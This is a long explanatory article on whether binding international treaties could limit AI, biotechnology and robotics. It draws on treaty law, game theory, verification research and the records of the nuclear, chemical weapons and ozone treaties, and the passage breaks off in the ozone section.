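# Could binding international treaties control AI, biotechnology and robotics?

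## What would count as a treaty-level control?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds its parties under international law. States have used treaties to ban biological and chemical weapons, cap the number of nuclear missiles and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Diplomats and scientists now ask whether treaties could also limit artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and robotics. AI covers computer systems that do work such as writing, programming and planning. Biotechnology uses living things and their parts to make medicines, crops and materials, increasingly by rewriting their genes. Robotics builds machines that sense their surroundings and act in them.

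AI, biotechnology and robotics are all dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment can serve civilian and military ends, or beneficial and harmful ones. They also bring wealth, military strength and influence to the states that lead in them. A government that accepts a limit therefore gives something up, and it will want to know exactly what it has promised and whether its rivals have promised the same.

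A treaty-level control must create a duty under international law and forbid or restrict something that states, or the firms and laboratories under their authority, would otherwise be free to do. This excludes the many non-binding announcements governments make on AI, biotechnology and robotics, as well as some treaties that bind states without limiting much.

### From negotiation to binding force

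The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for making, joining and leaving treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a convention, a protocol and an agreement can all be treaties. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. This matters less than it might seem because the convention codifies customary law, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade treaties. Customary law binds states through general practice and a shared belief that the practice is obligatory.

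Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but does not yet bind any state. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule. Elsewhere, every state that took part must consent. Some forums require consensus, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons.

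Signature comes next. For most treaties it is closer to the middle of the process than the end, although news reports often treat it as final. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, describes signature as expressing a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Signature carries one legal duty, set out in Article 18 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

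"Ratification" can mean two different acts. A parliament or another national body approves the treaty under the country's constitution, and the government deposits a formal document with the depositary, the office that keeps the original text and records who has joined. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, only the deposit counts internationally. Signatories generally have no deadline for making the deposit, and the delay is meant to give them time to pass the laws they will need to comply. A state that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

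Even a ratified treaty may bind nobody for years, because it enters into force only when the conditions in its text are met. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first treaty on AI, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. By late October 2026, the European Union and 20 states had signed, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, according to the status list in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention needed four more ratifications,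 at least three of them from members.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, suggests two reasons for the wait. One is administrative work, such as parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new domestic rules. The other is that entry into force would set up a conference of the parties, which could interpret the convention and gradually form common expectations of what it requires.

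Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law to justify a failure to do so. States that want to act sooner can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, although a state can normally stop applying it by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

A state may also try to join a treaty with a reservation, a statement made on signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provision for that state. The argument for reservations, given in the United Nations handbook, is that they can bring in states that would otherwise stay out. But they also leave parties to the same treaty with different duties, so treaties can forbid them. Even where a treaty doesn't mention reservations, a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Council of Europe's AI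 convention permits only one reservation, which concerns the division of powers inside federal states. A treaty that capped something of military value would probably have to be about as strict, since exempting one rival would remove the other's reason to accept the cap.

Parties can leave a treaty on the terms it sets. Under the AI convention, they can leave at any time and for any reason with three months' notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, then by default under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, parties cannot withdraw unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party that withdraws on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

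A party may also suspend its own obligations if another party's serious violation "radically changes the position of every party". Most arms control meets this condition, since each side gives up weapons only because the other does. A state may plead a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Parties to a treaty on AI would struggle to claim they had not foreseen rapid technical progress.

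Treaties on all three technologies have two important limits. A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state consents. A treaty of this kind also reaches companies only through the governments that join, so the way it applies to companies can differ between countries. The AI convention lets each party either apply its principles to private firms or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU declared that it would do so through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

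### Soft law, export controls and domestic law

Governments also use soft law, which the news often mentions alongside treaties. It consists of declarations, principles and voluntary commitments that states or firms announce but have no legal duty to keep. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm and resolved to cooperate on the risks. No parliament had to approve the text, and a government that ignores it breaks no law.

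An export control is a rule that a state imposes on sales from its own territory or of its own technology. In October 2022 the United States Department of Commerce began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has revised the rules several times since. Sellers who break them face penalties. China has promised nothing under these rules and remains free to design its own chips or restrict its own exports in return. Groups of states also align their controls. The Australia Group, an informal body of about forty states, does this for pathogens and laboratory equipment.

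Domestic law can also reach abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are established, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's online edition of the Act, sets out the clauses. An American developer with European customers therefore has duties that the US government never negotiated. The EU can change those duties alone, as it did in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) simplified how the Act takes effect. By contrast, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention would enter into force only after every party had accepted it.

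A treaty differs from other controls in its legal form, which is a poor guide to strength. An export control can cut a rival off from chips within days. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but it excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not cover research on unreleased systems. It is therefore hardly a control on the development of the most powerful AI systems. Portfolio applies the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive hard law" to this kind of agreement, which is binding in form but works, for now, mainly as a signal.

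### What a treaty would have to define

The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes even a film recommendation service. Proposals to limit dangerous AI usually target only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later.

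Compute means both the specialised chips that AI runs on and the amount of calculation they perform. That amount is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers against a vast body of data until it performs well. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model means using it once it is trained, for instance to answer questions, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the calculation that training took. The trained model is a file, which its owner or a thief can copy.

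Researchers routinely buy made-to-order DNA from companies, which assemble it from a sequence they supply and ship it to their laboratories. Because some sequences belong to dangerous viruses or toxins, many suppliers check both the order and the customer for signs of danger, a practice called gene synthesis screening.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone whose pilot chooses each target does not qualify, however advanced it is. A warehouse robot does not qualify either, although it may share motors, cameras and software with a machine that does.

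### Five points of control

A rule can restrict five activities involving a technology: research, production, possession, transfer and use. Treaties often cover several of these. The full title of the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines lists four: use, stockpiling (a form of possession), production and transfer. The rules below illustrate what a treaty might restrict for each activity; they are not texts under negotiation.

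| Point of control | AI | Biotechnology | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No experiments on AI that designs its own successors without human approval | No experiments meant to make a virus spread more easily between people | No development of autonomous weapons that target people |
| Production | No training run above an agreed amount of compute | No manufacture of DNA-making machines without built-in screening | No manufacture of armed robots that an operator cannot switch off |
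| Possession | Advanced chips only in registered data centres | Stocks of listed pathogens only in licensed laboratories | A ceiling on the number of autonomous weapons in each arsenal |
| Transfer | No export of advanced chips to states outside the treaty | No shipment of made-to-order DNA without a check on sequence and customer | No supply of autonomous weapons to armed groups |
| Use | No AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons | No release of engineered organisms without the consent of neighbouring states | No attack on a person without a human decision |

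A ban on research acts earliest, before a dangerous capability exists. It is hard to police, because research may need only a few people and ordinary equipment, and hard for governments to accept, because the same experiments often have peaceful purposes. Governments accept rules on use more readily because these leave civilian benefits alone, but the capability remains and a state can quickly break its commitment. Rules on production and possession tend to involve countable objects, such as chips or missiles, though copied files and vials of virus are much harder to count.

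The choice also determines whether a treaty covers things that already exist. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, it does not bind a party in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force. A cap on training would therefore not cover models trained earlier, and their owners could keep running them. Covering those models would require a rule on possession, transfer or use.

### How parties check on one another

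Verification is any process by which parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. The simplest tool is the declaration, in which a state reports what it has and where, such as the number of missiles at a base or the locations of certain laboratories. The other parties can then check the report. A state that means to cheat will leave a site out, which is why negotiators distinguish declared facilities from undeclared ones. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses a mild form of declaration. Within two years of joining, each party reports on the steps it has taken. Each party also sets up its own body to oversee compliance.

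In a routine inspection, officials from an international body or from other parties to the treaty visit a declared site and compare it with the declaration. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site that another party suspects, whether or not it has been declared. Both kinds require the host state to remain in the treaty and cooperate during the inspection. Russia left the European convention against torture on 1 November 2026, and UA.NEWS's *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports that the committee that monitors places of detention lost its mandate there as a result. Russian authorities had already refused to cooperate with the committee. States also hesitate to accept inspections because one thorough enough to prove compliance may expose secrets and make the inspected state less safe, a problem scholars call the transparency-security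 trade-off.

National technical means are a state's own methods of watching other states without their consent, such as satellites and intelligence. They may reveal what a state left out of its declaration. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them in their first nuclear arms agreements, in 1972, and promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellites photograph buildings and launchers well but cannot show the software inside.

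### Three tests for a proposed control

The first test is whether states would agree. A treaty that one state imposes on another by unlawful force is void, so the states that lead in a technology must expect to gain from the limit, or at least to lose less than they would without it. The second is whether states could detect violations soon enough to respond before the violator had gained much. The third is whether enough states would join and stay, since a treaty does not bind outsiders. Negotiators can include a minimum participation clause, which delays entry into force until a stated number or list of states has ratified, but they can seldom prevent members from withdrawing.

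The same proposal can do well on one test and badly on another. Governments might readily promise never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, since few leaders want to hand over that decision, but no rival is likely to be allowed to inspect the command software to confirm that the promise is being kept. A cap on the size of training runs would probably be easier to verify, because the chips and buildings used for training leave physical traces, but harder to agree on, because the states with the most chips and buildings have the most to lose.

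## When do states accept binding limits on a technology?

Two rival states may both build a new weapon even though each would prefer that neither did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models this situation with two simple games. In both, each state decides separately whether to race ahead with a technology or hold back. The table ranks the outcomes for one state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

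| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing wins the lead, and if the rival races, racing avoids falling behind. Both states therefore race and get their third-best outcome, although they could have had their second-best if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it. A treaty has to change the payoffs, usually by catching and punishing cheats.

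In the assurance game, a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too, and races only if it expects the rival to race. This makes a treaty easier to achieve, because it only has to assure each side that the other is holding back.

The games differ only in whether a state would rather win the race or have no race at all, and this depends on what its leaders believe about the danger. If they think a technology threatens only the side that comes second, they will still want to win, and the dilemma remains. If they think it would also harm the winner, for instance because an engineered virus would spread back across the border or because nobody could control a very capable AI system, they have much less reason to win. For both governments to hold back, each must believe this and know that the other does too. A government that thinks its rival sees no danger in winning will expect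 the rival to race, and will race too.

It also matters whether governments know where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this with laboratory experiments on climate cooperation. When players feared crossing a known threshold, the prisoner's dilemma became a coordination game, in which players want to match each other's choices, and cooperation was almost assured. Uncertainty about how bad the damage would be made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A player who contributes too little can push everyone, including itself, over a known threshold. When the threshold is unknown, each small shortfall only slightly raises the risk, so players are tempted to leave the effort to others.

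A separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that every group succeeded when players knew the exact threshold. Groups had particular trouble when players did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, although early signals of willingness to contribute helped.

Both experiments were designed with climate change in mind, and they tested people in a laboratory rather than governments. Still, frontier AI looks more like the uncertain case, because nobody can say with confidence how capable a model must be before it endangers the country that built it. A treaty could cap training compute at a precise number, but governments could still doubt that the danger begins there.

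### Why broad treaties may achieve little

When many countries are involved, each can hope to benefit from a treaty without joining it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) asks when a treaty can survive this temptation without a world government to enforce it. He calls such a treaty self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or cheating, and the other members would want to carry out the punishment they threaten.

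In his model, all countries are identical. If z countries cooperate, each of them receives −c + dz and each of the others receives bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, d is what each extra cooperator adds to the payoff of a country inside the group, and b is what each adds to the payoff of a country outside it.

One of his examples has five countries, with c = 4 and both b and d equal to 3. If all five cooperate, each gets 11. If none does, each gets 0. If one country leaves the full treaty, it gets 12, because the other four still cooperate and it no longer bears the cost. The four could threaten to abandon the treaty in response, but the threat is not credible, because they would get 0 each instead of the 8 they get by continuing. Members keep leaving for the same reason until only two remain. Those two get 2 each and stay, since if either left, the other would stop cooperating as well.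 The three outsiders get 6 each.

Barrett also considers a case in which b and d are 1 and c is 149. With 150 countries, all cooperate, but each gains just 1. If any country left, the remaining 149 would gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to stop is credible. That threat keeps countries in the treaty, but it is credible only because the members would lose so little by carrying it out. Barrett concludes that nearly worldwide cooperation can sustain itself only when the total gains from it are small.

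The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, is an apparent exception to Barrett's argument because nearly every country has joined. He argues that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if it acted alone. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. The treaty restricted trade with non-members, which made staying out less attractive.

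The result does not apply directly to AI or weapons. Countries are far from identical, and one state's decision to race may threaten its rival rather than merely deprive it of a benefit. Barrett also finds that two countries can always sustain full cooperation, so his pessimism is less relevant to a technology that two states dominate. It is more relevant to biotechnology, where many countries have capable laboratories.

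Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is act as if it had left. But he assumes that all countries can see what the others are doing, and cheating can be kept secret, unlike withdrawal, which a country has to announce.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that complying with a treaty is worth 10 to a state. Cheating is worth 30 if nobody notices and −20 if the other parties catch it and respond. If p is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is

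30 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 30 − 50p

Suppose a state gains 10 by complying with a treaty and 30 by cheating undetected, but loses 20 if it is caught. It complies when the expected value of cheating is below 10, which requires a chance of detection above 40%. At a 20% chance, cheating is worth 20 and the state cheats, while at 50% it is worth only 5 and the state complies. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation, though a larger gain from undetected cheating would raise the chance of detection needed.

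Deterrence depends as much on the penalty as on detection. If the other parties respond so weakly that a cheat still ends up with 5, p must exceed 0.8. If the cheat ends up with 10 or more, only certain detection could deter it, and even that might not. In a paper critical of arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that weak responses are a real problem. It says the US government is usually so anxious to protect the negotiating process that it avoids confronting violators and keeps complying with agreements they no longer follow.

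The example also leaves out the fear that the other side will cheat. Suppose that compliance is worth 10 if the rival also complies, and −10 if the rival secretly cheats. A state that sees a one-in-four chance of being cheated now values compliance at 5. If its payoffs from cheating stay the same, p must exceed 0.5. Inspections can therefore both deter a state from cheating and reassure it about its rival.

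Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a compliant state. If this happens one time in ten and the other parties punish the state as a cheat, the value of compliance falls from 10 to 7 and the required p rises to 0.46. False alarms are a particular danger where peaceful and forbidden work look alike.

The calculation also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, armed forces or companies may block a limit that would benefit the country but hurt them, and leaders may sign a weak one to please voters. Governments also want different things from arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, names three: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. He argues that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them when it negotiated limits on missile defences in 1972. A state seeking advantage will look for limits that fall hardest on its opponent, which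 gives the opponent a reason to refuse. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that we need to ask whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

### When inspections reveal too much

Even if a detection chance of 0.4 is enough, negotiators often can't reach it by adding inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They start from the premise that arming is expensive and that states could often agree on the same balance of power without it. A state can ease fears of secret cheating by letting the other side inspect, but this creates a transparency-security trade-off: a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how best to attack it.

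In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount that states place on future gains, a deal without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the cheating state would be armed than punished. On the left-hand side, S is the value the deal creates by sparing both states the cost of arming and conflict. The cheating state loses its share of S if its attempt succeeds and becomes known, or if the other state's intelligence services notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which they do with probability τ.

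Inspections raise τ, which makes the condition easier to meet. But they also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or arms race, and beyond some point that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough openness for the inspecting state to trust it, but not so much that the inspected state is unsafe. When the minimum openness needed for trust is higher than the maximum that is safe, no agreement is possible.

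In this model, the secrets that inspections would expose matter more than the temptation to cheat. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong that temptation. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of any violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of cases. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, chiefly at presidential palaces and at the office that both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons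 to hide.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could monitor them. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

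In the Cold War cases, states found ways around the problem. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972, after satellites had made inspections unnecessary. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them itself. The treaty banning these missiles, signed in 1987, used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

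Coe and Vaynman draw on archives and, for Iraq, on research that used captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. This is good evidence that the trade-off worries officials, but weaker evidence of how often it prevents agreement. They report that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how many treaties the trade-off prevented. A government that does not want a limit may also cite the risk of espionage as an excuse.

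### Telling military from civilian use

The trade-off is milder for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this variation to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how the military and civilian versions look, whether they are developed separately, how they are deployed, and how fast a civilian version could become a military one. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When integration is high, a close inspection is more likely to expose unrelated military or commercial secrets.

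Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. The table shows the pattern they found.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with several kinds of verification | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
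| **High integration** | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements checked by intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone" because technologies there require close inspections that states cannot safely allow. Nuclear technology falls outside it even though civilian and military plants look alike. The technology has few uses, so a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about the host's army or its wider economy.

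Space technology, for example, entered the dead zone as it developed. Early satellites had narrow and fairly obvious purposes. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had become important to ordinary military operations and to commerce. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

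Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s they used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made the agreements of the 1970s possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make a technology easier to control by keeping its military and civilian versions visibly separate, even without better ways to monitor it.

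Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory. But they did the classifying themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary lists no attempt to negotiate a limit on them and states may not have wanted one.

### Where AI, biotechnology and armed robots fall

Frontier AI appears to fall in the dead zone. The same model can summarise business documents or intelligence reports, and its military purpose may be invisible from outside the system. Armed forces and companies are also using AI in so many activities that a close inspection could reveal much besides the AI itself. In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict for these reasons that attempts to control AI's military uses will fail, although they left AI out of their data because it enables weapons rather than being one.

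Coe and Vaynman's prediction is less convincing for a cap on training. They note that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell military from civilian vehicles by banning the manufacture of both, though this would have greatly harmed their economies. A cap on the size of all training runs would work similarly. Inspectors would need to know how much compute a developer had used but not what the model was for, although states would also lose civilian benefits.

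In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computation in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort, using special hardware meant to protect secrets. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort. Their forecast for data centres depends on equipment that states have yet to build and install at scale.

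Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began. Dangerous organisms are microscopic, and much of the equipment for studying them is the same for military and civilian purposes. But they rate biotechnology's military integration as low and only its civilian integration as high, which suggests that inspections would threaten trade secrets more than military ones. They give chemical technology the same ratings but put it among the cases where intrusive inspections are possible. Their two dimensions alone therefore can't explain why chemical weapons have an inspection system and biological weapons do not.

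Some armed robots are easier to tell apart from civilian technology than others. Vaynman and Volpe classify drones as distinguishable until 2006, while most were specialised military aircraft, and as indistinguishable afterwards, once cheap civilian models had spread. A small armed quadcopter fits the later category. A robotic tank would be as easy to recognise as an ordinary one, so states might be able to check a limit on the number of such vehicles. A limit on their autonomy would be much harder to check, because a software update could make a remotely controlled vehicle autonomous without changing how it looks.

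For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use them rather than what they own. Other parties can often observe the effects of an attack without inspecting a factory, though only after the damage is done. This may not be enough for autonomous weapons, since observers could not necessarily tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

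## What does the record of earlier technology treaties show?

Outside trade and finance, most of the treaties that researchers have studied statistically did not achieve their aims. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* by pooling research on treaties about the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies measuring the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

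One study might measure trade and another child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). A high value means an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect may still be small.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, and some others may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

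The team also tested four design features. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. There are several reasons not to apply this finding directly to arms control, which relies heavily on oversight.

The review excluded treaties between only two countries, which ruled out most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. It also grew out of a plan to study health, and its published protocol is titled *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. Statistics of this kind work best when an outcome varies across many countries and years, but arms control tries to prevent rare events, and wars that did not happen cannot be counted. An average for environmental treaties can also hide a success as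 large as the Montreal Protocol.

The finding on enforcement also does not prove that adding sanctions to a draft treaty would make it work, because governments may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply. The team found larger effects at signature than at ratification, and none when treaties entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman attribute this to negotiation itself changing how governments behave, but governments may also sign after they have already decided to change.

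Oversight is less common in arms control agreements than the well-known treaties suggest. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how parties oversee them. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and classifies what the agreements provide for, not whether states obeyed them. The nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties give a better idea of what makes states comply.

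### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and could keep them, although they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed members to sharing it. Each also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb.

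The IAEA checks this promise through a system called safeguards. A state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for a first bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. They aim to detect the loss within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon.

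In Iraq, inspectors who checked only declared nuclear material missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered the programme. Part of it was in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not been allowed to enter.

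Inspectors caught North Korea lying about its plutonium. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams, all at one time. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant, analysed the particles and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning, but never found a penalty they were willing to impose that would persuade North Korea to give up the bomb.

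In 1997, in response to its experience in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state may conclude with the agency. A state that does so must also report work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. The state may cover sensitive equipment if it gives inspectors another way to settle their question. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. But joining is voluntary, and Iran, which had been applying a protocol provisionally, stopped in 2021.

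Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. The NPT is only part of the reason, because American promises of protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb. But the treaty made secret programmes slower and riskier, and it gave governments that had decided against a bomb a way to prove it. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991.

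### Chemical plants open to inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its parties and requires them to destroy their stocks. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The main difficulty is that industry needs some of the same substances. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The convention therefore lists chemicals and sets different rules according to how much civilian use each has. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare this through its government, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is subject to routine inspections. Inspectors can set their instruments to show only whether a sample contains listed chemicals, so they do not learn about the company's other processes.

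Biological weapons have no inspections comparable to those for chemical weapons, partly because of the amounts of material involved. A militarily useful chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, usually made from known ingredients, while someone can grow a biological weapon from a tiny sample. The chemical industry also came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because members stopped trading some of the listed chemicals with non-members, so a company whose government stayed out could lose customers.

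Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Few arms control treaties have eliminated so much. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop producing these weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, so the great powers gave up little.

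The convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state has ever requested one. A state that did might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing and could face a similar demand in return. After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the substance was, but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

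Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention have continued. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine as weapons in 2017 and 2018. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a penalty unlikely to deter a government fighting for survival. Western governments also blame Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations.

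### How the ozone treaty changed the incentives

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The first version would only have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Members can tighten the limits on gases already covered without each state having to ratify the change, and in 1992 they agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

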